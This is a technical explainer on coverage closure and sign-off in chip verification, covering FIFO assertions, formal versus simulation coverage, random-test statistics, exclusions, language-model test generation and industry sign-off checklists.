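If the FIFO is full and receives a read and a write together, it must still be full on the next cycle. The part before the arrow is the trigger, and the part after it is the requirement.

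The assertion cannot fail on a cycle in which the trigger does not occur, and engineers say that it passes vacuously. A test that never fills the FIFO could run for a million cycles with no assertion failures and never check this rule. Assertion coverage reveals this by counting how many times the trigger occurred and the simulator went on to evaluate the requirement. If the count is zero, the lack of failures is no evidence that the design follows the rule.

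In the 34-cycle test, the assertion is triggered once, with the write pointer at slot 6, and passes because the FIFO stays full. Assertion coverage is now 100% as well. The assertion itself is good, because it would have failed immediately if the same requests had arrived with the write pointer at slot 15, but the test never put the design in that state.

Formal tools can also produce vacuous passes. They consider every input that the engineer's assumptions allow, but those assumptions may exclude too much. If an engineer assumes that no write ever arrives while the FIFO is full, a tool can prove the assertion above without examining any case in which it applies. In *A Coverage-Driven Formal Methodology for Verification Sign-off*, Li, Chen and colleagues report that such excess constraints were common and hard to spot in their work at Intel. They therefore paired each check with a list of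 situations in which it had to be exercised. Formal tools can automatically generate an example that triggers a check, but they often found these examples inadequate because each shows only one behaviour, usually not the one they cared about.

Their results suggest that the extra work was worthwhile. They verified one block, a small programmable controller, entirely with formal tools, and proving the assertions from the original plan exposed about 80% of the 32 bugs they eventually found. They found the rest later, while closing coverage, which revealed assumptions that were too strict and requirements that nobody had turned into assertions. This evidence comes from only one block, and the team was making a case for its own method.

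### Why formal and simulation coverage don't add up

Given the FIFO assertion and correct assumptions, a formal tool should find the planted bug. The shortest sequence that triggers it is 31 writes, with reads alongside to make room, followed by one cycle of reading and writing together. The tool would return that sequence as a counterexample. If it ran out of capacity after 30 cycles, it would have found nothing wrong. Li and colleagues accept such partial results only after checking that the search went deep enough.

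Formal tools and simulators have different strengths, so teams often split a chip between them and want one coverage figure for the whole. Eslinger and colleagues, who work at Siemens, say this is the most common request they get from customers. But a covered line means something different in each tool. In simulation, the line ran during some test, even if the test wasn't aimed at it. The stricter kind of formal coverage counts a line only if the tool needed it to prove some property. When Eslinger and colleagues ran the same property on a small state machine both ways, simulation covered most of the design. The formal proof used a few output assignments and none of the state logic, because the property was true in every state.

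Adding the two together can therefore hide a gap. Suppose simulation had never produced a read and a write together while the FIFO was full, so the faulty line showed up as a coverage hole. An engineer could write a property that merely restates the line: when the FIFO is full and receives both requests, the slot number goes up by one, returning to 0 after 15. A formal tool would prove this property because the faulty code does exactly that. The merged report would then show the hole as closed and code coverage at 100%, even though the property tests no requirement and the FIFO still loses 16 words. Eslinger and colleagues demonstrate this on a design of their own and label their property "bogus".

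They recommend closing code coverage separately in each tool and keeping the results separate. If a team combines the results, it should plan from the start which whole modules each tool will verify. *Cohesive Coverage Management* (Dasgupta, Hazra and colleagues, 2012) traces the mismatch to planning. Engineers traditionally wrote formal and simulation plans in different notations with different coverage goals, and the paper proposes a common framework for both.

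Li and colleagues combined results into a single figure at Intel, but by requirement rather than by line of code. Their plan assigned each group of requirements to one tool. A requirement's score was the share of its listed situations that the tool had reached. For requirements assigned to formal tools, the score fell to zero if the matching check failed or its proof was too shallow. This seems a sounder basis for a total, since proving a trivial property about a line adds nothing to the total unless the plan calls for it, but it still depends on the plan being complete.

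### A small model or a large one

The obvious response to the FIFO bug is to add more bins. The table compares several coverage models by whether filling all their bins would guarantee that a test triggers the bug.

| Coverage model | Bins | Forces the bug? |
|---|---|---|
| Fill level × operation | 20 | No |
| The same × reset | 40 | No |
| Fill level × operation × previous operation × reset | 160 | No |
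| Fill level × operation × write slot | 320 | Yes |
| Exact fill level × operation × write slot × reset | 2,176 | Yes |
| The original 20, plus one bin for the wrap at full | 21 | Yes |

A model eight times the size of the original misses the bug, and one extra bin is enough to catch it. Catching the bug depends on whether the model includes the variable involved, in this case the position of the write pointer. A team that doesn't know which variable that will be can include everything it can think of, as in the model with 2,176 bins. That is practical for a single FIFO, but each added variable multiplies the number of bins, and a large chip has many blocks more complicated than this one.

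SiCortex's engineers had about 150,000 bins and ran about 50,000 tests a day, which meant nearly 100,000 updates to the coverage database every second. Storing a count for every bin in every test would have taken about 30 gigabytes a day, so they kept only the four best tests for each bin. They also limited the model to 150,000 bins to fit their hardware. Computers have improved a good deal since 2009, but the time engineers spend on holes is harder to reduce. If tests miss just 1% of 150,000 bins, engineers have to examine 1,500 cases, many of which will turn out to be impossible or unimportant.

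Coverage models often grow large by accident. Ellis and Jain describe crosses that tools automatically expand into thousands or even millions of unwanted bins, and they advise engineers to list the combinations they need. Snyder and Woods-Corwin found that crosses of more than three or four variables became unwieldy. A large model can still be manageable when a tool does the searching. Li and colleagues' block had 18,737 functional cover points for 104 requirements, about 180 each, and their formal tools reached every cover point.

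A small model takes little compute to run and is easy to read, and every hole in it probably deserves attention. But each bin treats many different situations as equivalent. The bin for a read and write at full covers all 16 positions of the write pointer, 15 of which are harmless.

A team could keep the small model and require more hits per bin, but those hits may all use the same slot. If every slot were equally likely each time, 50 simultaneous reads and writes at full would miss slot 15 only about 4% of the time. But 50 tests that each reset the FIFO, write 16 words and then read and write once would all use slot 0. At SiCortex, Snyder and Woods-Corwin found that a bin could collect 50,000 hits because every test hit it once, often during start-up. They began to report two percentages, one for all bins hit by any test and a stricter one for bins that at least one test had hit more than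 ten times. In one example, the figures were 71.1% and 58.0%.

The other option, in the last row of the table, is a small model with a few extra bins for the risky details of the implementation. The designer is best placed to write these bins, because someone who added a lap bit knows that wrapping is easy to get wrong, and a verification engineer working from the specification has no reason to think about it. Snyder and Woods-Corwin argue that when a detail of the RTL makes the coincidence of two rare conditions interesting, the designer should add a coverage item for it, preferably while writing the code. SiCortex's designers found SystemVerilog's coverage syntax too cumbersome for this because one item could take half a dozen extra lines. The company built a preprocessor that cut it to one.

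## Closing the gaps: from random runs to the last uncovered cases

Once the coverage model is in place, the team runs a large batch of random tests, merges their coverage results, lists the bins that no test has reached, and finds out why each was missed. Depending on the reason, an engineer changes the generator's constraints, writes a directed test, proves that the bin can't be reached, or excludes it. The team then runs another batch and checks which bins remain uncovered, repeating the process as needed.

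The early rounds need little human effort. Random tests quickly reach 80% to 85% of code and functional coverage, according to the Google paper *Specification-Grounded Adaptive Triage and Formal Invariant Exclusion Synthesis* (Mohan, 2026). Covering the rest takes engineers weeks or months.

### Running and merging

Each run in a batch starts from a different seed, so one test can produce hundreds of different simulations. A tool merges the results, normally counting a bin as covered if any run reached it.

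The team has to be careful about which runs it merges. In *SIMT-Aware Lockstep Verification and Functional-Coverage Closure Methodology*, Moussa, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report that for Vortex, an open-source graphics processor (GPU), they left out every run that failed, including runs in which only an assertion had fired. They also kept separate results for each version of the chip. A version with two clusters of cores had 8,275 coverage instances, the single-cluster version had 2,256, and merging the two sets made the percentages too low.

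Even a passing run can add coverage it shouldn't. Vortex had a faulty reset circuit whose output was undefined for one clock cycle. During that cycle, blocks that should have been in reset ran their normal code, and the simulator counted those branches as covered. Branch coverage fell from 95.1% to 94.5% after the team repaired the circuit, though another change between the two measurements may explain part of the drop. Two assertions had reported the fault from the start, but the engineers had rewritten them to ignore undefined values to get the testbench running, and left them that way for months.

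### Why random runs stall

Suppose a coverage model has n bins, and each random test hits exactly one of them with equal probability. When k bins are still open, a test has a k-in-n chance of hitting a new one, so the next new bin takes n/k tests on average. Adding up these waits gives

expected tests to hit every bin = n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n).

The sum in brackets is the nth harmonic number. Hitting every bin with random tests is an example of the coupon collector's problem, which *General Coverage Models* (2025) traces to early probability theory. On average, it takes about 72 tests to cover 20 bins and about 905 to cover 160.

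Most of those tests go on the last few bins. After m tests, the expected number of bins hit is n × (1 − (1 − 1/n)^m), a formula that Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NOVA*, build into a tool for speeding up closure. For 160 bins it gives these figures:

| Tests run | Bins hit | New bins in the latest 160 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 101 | 101 |
| 320 | 138 | 37 |
| 480 | 152 | 14 |
| 640 | 157 | 5 |
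| 800 | 159 | 2 |

The last eight bins take about 435 of the 905 tests, nearly half the total for 5% of the coverage.

Real bins differ in how likely tests are to hit them, which makes the end of the curve much longer. If a test hits a bin with probability p, the chance that N tests all miss it is (1 − p)^N. That chance falls to 5% when N is about 3/p. A bin that one test in a thousand hits therefore needs about 3,000 tests for a 95% chance of a hit, and a one-in-a-million bin needs about three million.

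Some ordinary-looking bins are far rarer than that. For example, a team verifying a processor will want to test it comparing two equal numbers. If the generator draws two 32-bit operands independently, they match on average once in 4.3 billion tests, so a 95% chance of at least one match takes about 13 billion tests. Even if every simulated clock cycle tested a new pair, a simulator running 50,000 cycles a second would take about three days to run that many tests for this one bin.

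Published results show the same plateau. In *Formal-Verification-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Non-Intrusive Last-Mile Coverage Closure*, Liu, Mishra and colleagues (2026) started with an OpenTitan encryption block that still had 44 of its 271 bins open after 3,000 random runs. Another 20 runs closed one of them. Moussa and colleagues ran 90 more random programs on Vortex, each different, and closed no functional bins.

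Peng and colleagues note that teams often treat such a plateau, or the end of the time budget, as closure. This is risky because a team can't tell from the curve alone whether the remaining bins are rare, impossible, or blocked by a testbench mistake.

### Finding out why a bin is open

Holes often share a cause. If no test switches on a certain mode, every line, condition and signal that depends on it shows up as a separate hole. Mohan's tool, ARGUS, grouped 7,064 holes in an encryption block by likely cause, such as an unused operating mode or a stall that no test had triggered. This produced 56 clusters, few enough for an engineer to investigate in reasonable time.

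Sometimes bins stay uncovered because of a mistake in the testbench. A constraint that is slightly too tight excludes some legal inputs, and then no seed will reach the bins that need those inputs. *GraphCov RTL Graph Based Test Biasing for Exploring Uncharted Coverage Landscape* cites a technique for detecting and removing such constraints.

The coverage model can be wrong too. Vortex has a memory divided into banks, and Moussa and colleagues wanted to see two requests collide at the same bank. The bin for this case was still empty after more than 70,000 clock cycles, and it stayed empty when they ran programs that aimed every thread in a group at one bank. Their coverpoint counted requests the memory had accepted, and each bank accepts only one per cycle, so it could never record a collision. When they counted the requests offered to the memory instead, they recorded 169 collisions. Excluding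 the original bin as impossible would have been correct, but it would have left these collisions unmeasured.

Other holes are in code that can't run. A Siemens blog post lists unused functions in reused blocks, configuration settings, and bugs among the sources of this dead code. Mohan found a harmless case in a memory arbiter, where an RTL generator had given write-response logic to nine read-only ports. But a bug can also make useful code unreachable, and the two cases look the same on a coverage report. Engineers therefore need to know why code is dead before they exclude it.

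### Steering the generator towards a hole

If a bin is reachable but rarely hit, the easiest remedy is usually to change the probabilities in the stimulus generator. Suppose the generator for the FIFO in the previous section requests a write on 30% of cycles and, independently, a read on 50%. The FIFO drains faster than it fills, so it is full on only about one cycle in a million, and a simultaneous read and write at full occurs about once in 6.4 million cycles.

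If the engineer swaps the two percentages, a correct FIFO is full on 57% of cycles, and the simultaneous read and write at full occurs about once every 12 cycles. With the planted bug in the design, the FIFO would usually lose its 16 words within a few hundred cycles, and the scoreboard would report the loss. The engineer would find the bug while trying to fill a different gap, much as Digital's engineers did when they adjusted their generator for the Alpha 21164. The old settings should stay in the batch because the FIFO is almost never empty under the new ones.

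The matching operands need a constraint that links the two values:

```systemverilog
rand bit [31:0] a, b;
rand bit        same;

constraint match_sometimes {
  same dist {1 := 10, 0 := 90};   // 1 on 10% of draws
  same -> (b == a);
  solve same before a, b;
}
```

The solver first decides whether to force a match, which it does on 10% of draws, and then picks the operands. The other 90% of draws are as random as before. A 95% chance of hitting the bin now takes about 30 tests instead of 13 billion.

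Some situations need a sequence of events that stays unlikely however the odds are adjusted, so the engineer writes a directed test or a more specialised generator for them. Vortex runs its threads in groups. When a branch splits a group, the hardware runs one side and stores the other on a stack for later, so nested branches make the stack deeper. None of 50 random programs reached the fourth level of the stack. Moussa and colleagues then built a second generator to produce nested branches and awkward memory accesses, and its 57 programs reached the fourth level and also caused the bank collisions. They conclude that the remaining holes need a different kind of test and that running more of the same kind does not help.

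### Proving that a case can't happen

Eslinger and colleagues define a point in a design as unreachable if no combination of inputs can bring the circuit to it. Simulation can't prove that a point is unreachable, however long it runs, so engineers use formal verification. They write a property describing the uncovered case and use a formal tool to search for a way to reach it.

Suppose, for example, that an engineer wants to exclude the values 17 to 31 for the FIFO's five-bit word count. The proof first shows that the count is 0 after reset. It then shows that if the count is at most 16 on one cycle, it is also at most 16 on the next, because a write without a read raises it only when it is below 16. The count therefore never reaches 17. Proofs about larger designs often follow the same pattern, although the tool may have to discover other facts about the design before it can prove the second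 step.

A search that stops after a fixed number of cycles is much weaker evidence that a case cannot occur than a proof covering any number of cycles, because the case might still occur on the next cycle. Liu and colleagues therefore removed a bin from their total only when the tool had completed such a proof.

After thousands of random runs and a round of guided search had missed 190 coverage bins in two OpenTitan blocks, researchers used a formal tool to check how many of them were reachable.

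| Result of the formal search | Encryption block | Entropy source |
|---|---|---|
| The tool found a way to reach the bin | 22 | 94 |
| The tool proved the bin unreachable | 2 | 10 |
| No conclusion | 6 | 56 |

A team that had excluded all 190 on the grounds that nothing had ever hit them would have hidden at least 116 reachable cases.

Engineers working on CV32E40P, an open-source processor core, used two kinds of proof on its controller. The Eclipse Foundation's *RTL Code Coverage Hole in cv32e40p_controller module lines 1241* describes three combinations of conditions that no simulation had produced. For each combination, the engineers wrote an assertion that it never occurs, and a formal tool proved all three assertions.

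Eclipse Foundation's *RTL Code Coverage Hole in cv32e40p_controller module lines 632 and 642* (2025) describes how engineers handled two uncovered branches elsewhere in the controller. They deleted the four lines involved and used a formal tool to look for any sequence of inputs that would make the shortened core behave differently from the original. The tool found none, and they concluded that the branches were unreachable. The comparison shows only that the lines don't affect the core's outputs, because a branch could run without any visible effect. That is still a good reason not to spend more time trying to cover the branches.

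Deleting the dead code would have been the cleanest fix, but by then any change to the RTL would have meant repeating long formal runs and updating every exclusion file. The OpenHW Foundation says the project used formal methods to speed up the verification of more than 300 additional instructions, which gives some idea of the work involved. The engineers excluded the branches instead. *Add RTL Code Coverage waivers* (dd-BeeNee, 2024) records that proven exclusions reduced the controller's open holes from 24 to 17.

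### When an exclusion is wrong

An exclusion raises the coverage percentage without any new test. If tests have hit 95 of 100 bins and an engineer excludes the other five, coverage goes from 95% to 100%. The report no longer lists those five as holes, so if one of them was reachable, nobody has a reason to look for it again.

A formal proof reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the proof relies on assumptions about which inputs are legal. The previous section described a mistaken assumption that no write arrives while the FIFO is full. Under that assumption, a tool could prove that the bin for a read and write at full is unreachable, and the team would then exclude it. Liu and colleagues checked for this kind of mistake by relaxing groups of assumptions and rerunning the proofs. All 12 proofs of unreachability still held.

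A proof may also hold for only one version of a design. CV32E40P can include a floating-point unit, which handles numbers with fractions, and its designers can choose how many cycles the unit takes. Eclipse Foundation's *RTL Code Coverage Hole in cv32e40p_EX_stage module line 237 and 241* (2025) describes a combination that the engineers proved unreachable for latency settings of zero and two cycles, because at those settings every floating-point instruction takes either a single cycle or several. Reusing the exclusion with another setting would require a new proof. Vortex's exclusions also depend on its configuration. The path that synchronises different cores is unreachable in a single-core version, so Moussa and colleagues exclude it there but keep it in the total for versions with two or more cores.

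They also use a program to generate exclusions, and each one must cite the line of RTL that makes the case impossible. For example, one assertion about a write response can never be triggered because the RTL permanently ties the "ready" signal to 1. They report a bin as uncovered if it is reachable but no test has hit it.

Before the team accepts a merged result, an automatic gate compares the exclusions with the raw coverage data. If any test has hit an excluded bin, the bin is reachable, and the gate blocks the merge. On its first run, the gate caught two faulty exclusions, one of which had been in use for weeks.

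This check takes little effort and any team could adopt it, but it catches a wrong exclusion only after some test has reached the bin. An excluded bin that is reachable but that no test has hit would pass, and engineers are most tempted to exclude rare bins. The check is useful alongside proof but can't replace it.

Without such a gate, a wrong exclusion from code coverage may go unnoticed. In *Code coverage equivalent of illegal_bins*, an engineer on an industry forum asks whether code coverage has anything like the illegal bins of functional coverage, since an excluded line can run without triggering a warning.

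### Software that chooses the next test

Closure involves a lot of repetitive searching, so it is an obvious candidate for automation. In the 2026 industry survey, 82.8% of 604 participants reported using AI in verification beyond evaluation or pilot projects, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated across the process. The survey counted older machine-learning and optimisation methods as AI, so the 82.8% may include teams that don't use language models. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* lists debugging, generating tests and testbenches, and analysing coverage as the leading uses. The main barriers were fitting AI into existing tools, the quality and availability of data, and trust in the results; cost was not among them.

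Several tools keep the team's existing tests and look for better settings. NOVA modifies the constraint solver so that many of its choices have an adjustable probability, and tunes those probabilities by Bayesian optimisation. This method uses the runs so far to build a rough statistical model of how the settings affect coverage. It then tries settings with high predicted coverage, or settings for which there is little data, and updates the model with the result. NOVA also chooses which category of test to run next, based on which bins earlier tests in each category hit.

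Peng and colleagues tried NOVA on a timer, a serial port, a bus interface and two processors. Coverage rose 1.43 to 2.82 times as fast as with random selection or an earlier machine-learning method, with an average of 1.86. Even so, not every design came close to closure. The timer reached 98.3%, but CV32E40P, one of the two processors, reached only 79.5% and the bus interface 74.2%. The total for the bus interface still included states that can't occur, so no stimulus could have brought its coverage to 100%.

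Liu and colleagues combined Bayesian optimisation with formal verification. Their tool starts from an uncovered bin and traces backwards through the RTL to find which testbench settings could affect it. For one bin in the encryption block, this narrowed the settings from 44 to 28. They then compared three ways of choosing 20 further simulations, starting from the same coverage results each time.

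| How the 20 simulations were chosen | New bins, encryption block | New bins, entropy source |
|---|---|---|
| Existing random generator | 1 | 13 |
| Random choice among the relevant settings | 3 | 21 |
| Bayesian optimisation of those settings | 14 | 42 |

After this round, the formal tool sorted the remaining bins as described above, and the search used information about how hard each one was to reach. Another 20 simulations closed 20 bins in the encryption block and 93 in the entropy source, which supplies the chip with random numbers. One of the bins required the encryption block to use a 256-bit key from a separate hardware port in a particular mode, and 3,000 random runs had missed it. The formal tool showed in about 11 seconds that the design could reach that bin in two clock cycles, and the fifth guided simulation hit it.

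Much of the gain was accidental. The search was targeting only 3 of those 20 bins and 17 of the 93 when it hit them. It hit the rest because the chosen tests stressed the whole block. Liu and colleagues ran each comparison only once, and they did not test the second round without the formal results, so it is unclear how much those results helped. Final coverage was 96.3% for the encryption block and 97.1% for the entropy source, or 97.0% and 97.5% after removing the bins they had proved unreachable. Reporting both figures shows how much of the coverage came from tests.

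### Automatic exclusions

The difference between those two figures is much larger for Mohan's ARGUS, which writes exclusions as well as tests. It searches the structure of the RTL for evidence that a hole is unreachable, such as signals with fixed values, loop limits, and states that can't occur together. Across five designs it generated 21,071 exclusions. Mohan checked them all and found none that removed a reachable point.

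| Block | Coverage from tests | Points excluded | Coverage after exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial port | 96.5% | 70 | 100% |
| I2C bus controller | 93.7% | 246 | 100% |
| AES encryption core | 78.5% | 4,120 | 100% |
| Data-layout converter for an AI chip | 65.4% | 2,756 | 100% |

All four blocks finish at 100%, but in the layout converter, tests reached barely two thirds of the points and the rest were excluded. This doesn't necessarily mean the testing was poor, because most of the excluded points are individual signal bits that never change, such as the upper bits of an address bus connected to a small memory.

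The encryption core shows why the reasons for exclusions matter. Of its 4,120 excluded points, 4,016 belong to wiring for masking, a defence against attackers who measure the chip's power use to extract a key. Mohan tested a version with masking switched off, where that wiring always carries zeros, so the exclusions are correct for that version. A team that switched masking on and kept the old exclusion file could report 100% coverage without testing the defence.

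### Language models that write the tests

A language model can also write new tests while a simulator measures their coverage. In *Spec2Cov*, Lowe, Hilaneh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write constrained-random tests from a design's specification and a list of its inputs and outputs. Their program ran the tests, sent back any errors, and then showed the model which lines were still uncovered, for up to 20 rounds. They withheld the RTL code until the first random tests had run, because a model that reads the code too early may write tests that repeat the code's mistakes.

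They tried this on 26 designs of between 14 and about 4,500 lines, and 16 of them reached 100% line coverage. The lowest score was 49%, for a memory-card controller that was also the largest design. The other six hard designs scored between 56% and 100%, and the average across all 26 was 91%. These figures combine the best results of several runs. The abstract understates the results by reporting 100% on simpler designs and "up to" 49% on more complex ones. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are far more capable, so the low scores on large designs are a poor guide to what a language model could do now.

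In *Independent Data-Integrity Verification for LLM-Driven Functional Coverage Closure in Hardware Design*, Vedantam (2026) built an agent, a program that calls a language model repeatedly and acts on its answers. The agent reads the simulator's coverage report and picks one uncovered bin. It sends the RTL and the bin's name to the model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and requests a directed test. It then runs the test, merges the new coverage with the old, and moves on to another bin. It never relies on the model's description of what a test has covered.

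| Design | Bins | Hit before the agent started | Hit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO with separate read and write clocks | 36 | 33 | 36 |
| Serial transmitter | 18 | 16 | 18 |
| Bridge between two buses | 46 | 31 | 46 |

All 12 of the runs that Vedantam counted reached 100% coverage within eight rounds, and ten of them needed four or fewer. One of the slower runs cost about 50 cents. The designs were small, with at most 15 bins to close, and Vedantam cautions that the runs came from several versions of the agent, used only one model, and had no comparison with other methods. Running more random seeds might have closed some of the same bins. The agent kept notes on what it had learned, and it made no progress when it started with notes from an earlier session. Vedantam cleared the notes before each successful run.

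The most serious limit is that the scoreboards never checked the tests the model had written. A scoreboard had to report no errors before the agent could stop, but it ran only its own fixed inputs. To show that the scoreboards could detect errors, Vedantam gave them 14 wrong expected values, and they flagged all 14. This is a weaker check than mutation analysis, which plants faults in the design itself. A generated test could still cover a bin by driving the design in a way the specification forbids, and Vedantam did not measure how often that happened.

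People make this kind of mistake too. Vedantam had used a handwritten FIFO testbench for more than 50 days before adding a monitor that could check the data during any test. The monitor soon showed that the testbench was timing some reads by the write clock. This caused extra reads and real data errors, even though the design worked correctly. Vedantam later attached the monitor by hand to one of the model's FIFO tests, and all 463 checks passed.

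## Signing off: what is required besides the percentage

A block can reach 100% coverage while a tenth of its tests are failing, or just after a designer has rewritten part of it. Chip teams therefore treat coverage as one item on a longer checklist and hold a sign-off review to decide whether the block is ready to proceed. Several teams have published their checklists, which overlap a good deal but differ in how much they leave to judgement.

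### OpenTitan's stages, and how one processor met them

OpenTitan, the open-source security chip, moves each block through a series of verification stages. At V1 the block has a reviewed test plan and a testbench that can run a basic test. At V2 every planned test exists, and V3 is the final stage. Open Se Cura's *Signoff Checklist*, a Google project's copy of the criteria, gives these thresholds:

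| Condition | V2 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | 90% | 100% |
| Functional coverage | 70% | 100% |
| Nightly random tests, many seeds each | 90% pass | 100% pass, for at least a week |
| Assertions given to formal tools | 90% proven | 100% proven |
| Bugs | High-priority ones closed, causes of the rest known | All closed, in design and testbench |
| Simulator warnings | No limit | None |

V2 also requires a review by the block's designers, one or two fellow verification engineers and the chip's architects, who check the exclusions for gaps. If someone finds a bug outside simulation, the team must reproduce it in simulation before closing it. Otherwise the tests could miss the same fault if a later edit brought it back.

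An intermediate stage, V2S, covers the chip's defences against attack. The coverage thresholds stay the same, but the team has to redo its exclusions because tests of the defences inject faults, as an attacker might. A fault can cause code to run that a formal tool had classed as unreachable.

The design also has to stop changing. Under OpenTitan's *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions*, the RTL freezes, except for bug fixes, once every block reaches V2 or V2S. After V3, any fix must be an engineering change order, a controlled patch to a finished design. If someone finds a bug in a signed-off block, OpenTitan returns the block to development and requires a new sign-off.

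*Verification Stages* shows the checklist engineers filled in for Ibex, the processor core inside OpenTitan. Ibex has reached V2S, and every V3 item is marked "Not Started". The item for all tests passing is marked complete, although one test, which mixes traps, interrupts and debug requests, fails with many seeds. V2 requires only one passing seed per test, and the engineers consider this test part of V3.

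The engineers also count coverage from some tests that never finished. Random settings for the processor's memory protection often leave it almost no memory it is allowed to run code from, so it progresses slowly, faulting repeatedly, until the test times out. The engineers investigated and concluded that these tests were slow and the processor was behaving correctly. A reference model checked its behaviour throughout. The decision seems reasonable, but the checklist entry is marked only "Complete", so a reviewer would need to read the notes to know about it.

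V3 may be more of a goal than a requirement for manufacture. In a later release note, lowRISC, the non-profit that manages OpenTitan, listed blocks that had barely changed since an earlier tape-out as signed off at V2S. Those blocks were apparently manufactured without reaching V3.

### Arm's "100% explained"

The processor designer Arm sets lower percentages than V3 but requires a reason for everything below them. Chattar (2020), in *Signoff Criteria for Verification by Thinking Ahead*, lists these targets:

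| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Line, branch and toggle coverage | 95%, 100% explained |
| State-machine and condition coverage | High 90s, 100% explained |
| Functional coverage, tier 1 | 100% |
| Functional coverage, tier 2 | High 90s, 100% explained |
| Full set of tests, including stress tests | 100% pass |
| Assertions | No errors, every warning analysed |
| Long random runs | Target number of cycles with no failure |
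| Bugs | All tracked, high-severity RTL bugs closed |

An engineer therefore has to account for each line in the remaining 5%. With two tiers, a team can't make up for a missing essential case with a dozen minor ones.

Arm also tracks requirements from the product specification down to the coverage report. Engineers split each requirement into smaller ones until each can be linked to a coverpoint, an assertion, a check or a test. If nobody planned to test a feature, its requirement has no evidence linked to it, which a coverage report alone would not show.

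Infineon's microcontrollers go into airbags and steering, and about 100 teams verify them. Blackmore (2020), in *Pre-silicon digital verification sign-off at Infineon ATV MC*, wants every target to be an unambiguous pass or fail, so that all the teams apply it the same way. Infineon counts a bin only if a passing test hit it, so it would presumably reject the Ibex time-outs.

At Graphcore, which designs AI chips, engineers fill in a sign-off certificate with questions such as whether functional coverage is 100%. Reviewers discuss only the answers that aren't "yes". *Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* (Wood, 2020) allows a test to be failing at sign-off, but only if the team understands the failure and has traced it to the testbench. *Coverage closure isn't done when the number hits 100%* (2026), a verification engineer's blog post, is stricter and allows no unresolved error messages, including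 those that supposedly don't matter. An unexplained failure could be a bug that a checker has already caught, so ignoring it defeats the purpose of the checker.

### Reading a bug-discovery curve

A bug-discovery curve plots the total number of bugs found against the amount of testing done. It usually climbs steeply, then levels off as bugs become harder to find. Simulated cycles make a better horizontal axis than dates, because a curve drawn by date would also flatten during a week when the computers were busy with other work. In *Finding Bugs versus Proving Absence of Bugs*, an account of processor verification at Arm, Reid gives the usual rule: "you are done when the bug curve flattens off".

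Real curves are bumpy, so Malka and Ziv, in *Design Reliability* (1998), applied statistical tests to data from two PowerPC processors. One of them, the Laplace test, checks whether discoveries cluster early in a period. If a team finds n bugs during T cycles, the standard form is

u = (average discovery time − T/2) × √(12n) ÷ T.

Suppose a team finds 12 bugs in 100 million cycles, and the average point of discovery is 30 million cycles in. Then u = (30 − 50) × 12 ÷ 100 = −2.4. A value below −2 is good evidence that discovery is slowing, while anything between −2 and 2 could be chance. On one of the processors, u rose for a while between 200 and 500 million cycles, when the team began testing a major function and found a new batch of bugs.

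Malka and Ziv also tried to forecast bugs in the other processor, which had yielded 719 in 68 billion cycles, by fitting three standard models to that history. The models predicted totals of 756, 810 and 886 bugs by 120 billion cycles. The predicted average gaps between bugs at that point were 4.3 billion, 750 million and 355 million cycles, a twelvefold range from the same data. In a check three months later, the team had found 794 bugs by 105 billion cycles, close to the 790 that the best-fitting model had predicted.

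A forecast of this kind assumes that testing will continue in much the same way. Neither the forecast nor the curve includes bugs that those tests never reach.

Intel came across this problem on the Pentium 4. It had written more than 12,000 new tests to explore the processor's instruction set, but engineers found that those tests took under 10% of the paths through the microcode, the built-in routines for complicated instructions. Bentley, in *Validating the Intel® Pentium® 4 Microprocessor*, attributes this to test writers arranging memory to avoid slow events such as page faults, because the full-chip simulation ran at about three clock cycles a second. More runs of the same tests would have kept the coverage curve flat. Once the writers changed the tests to include those events, they found several bugs in logic that no test had touched.

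A block can reach full coverage and still contain a bug. Semiconductor Engineering's *Bug Escapes And The Definition Of Done*, which promotes an analysis tool, describes a block with 100% code and functional coverage whose tests all followed similar patterns. None had made a FIFO overflow, emptied it and made it overflow again. An engineer wrote a test that did this and found a bug.

A flat curve is much better evidence if the team has recently tried something different, such as looser constraints or a new generator, and still found nothing. Bentley's team used cycles run, coverage gained and bugs found together as a rough gauge of readiness for tape-out. If cycles keep rising but the other two figures don't, the tests may just be repeating earlier ones.

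Wood asks what to do about a team that has found and fixed three bugs a week for four weeks, right up to tape-out day. All the known bugs are closed, but at that rate another week would probably turn up about three more.

### Long runs without failure

Soak testing means running random tests in bulk, after they have stopped finding bugs, to build confidence that few remain. The rarer the bugs a soak would probably have caught, the more confidence it gives. By the estimate in the previous section, a soak of N runs has about a 95% chance of catching any particular bug that appears on average once in N/3 runs.

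| Soak rule | Clean run | Bug it would catch with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan: a week of nightly runs, 100 seeds per test | 700 runs of each test | One in about 230 runs |
| Graphcore: over 10 times the seeds that found the last bug | 5,000 runs, if the last bug took 500 | One in about 1,700 runs |
| Motorola: 40 billion random cycles | 40 billion cycles | One in about 13 billion cycles |

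Graphcore's rule has the advantage of adjusting to the design. If the last bug took 500 seeds to find, the rule guards against bugs about three times as rare.

Motorola's figure of 13 billion cycles, which Albin reports in *Nuts and Bolts of Core and SoC Verification*, equals 13 seconds of operation for a 1-gigahertz chip. This comparison understates the testing, because random tests stress a design much harder than ordinary software does. Malka and Ziv did not determine how many cycles of real use one test cycle equals.

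All these calculations assume that the design stays fixed. A fix can introduce a new fault, as happened on Intel's Banias. SemiWiki therefore lists cycles since the last RTL change separately from cycles since the last bug. Running more cycles also can't make up for an over-tight constraint.

Repeated hits on the same bin can expose a bug like the one planted in the FIFO, so soak runs can be useful even though most add little coverage. Chattar describes a machine-learning tool that chose 2,650 tests and matched the functional coverage of the original 5,976, but the other 3,326 weren't necessarily useless.

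### Whether "done" can be defined

Hardee's definition of sign-off, quoted earlier, is that no checker is failing and coverage has reached a defined level. In the same Semiconductor Engineering article, Narain, who heads the toolmaker Real Intent, objects that "there really isn't a good model to predict that we are done". Narain says a team does what it can with the people and time available, and takes some risks. According to a SemiWiki post, teams stop when they run out of time and put the bugs they know about in an errata list, sometimes over 100 pages long, with suggested software workarounds.

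Most Motorola projects combined several criteria for signing off. Albin's list of these includes coverage goals and a diminishing bug rate, but also "a certain date on the calendar reached".

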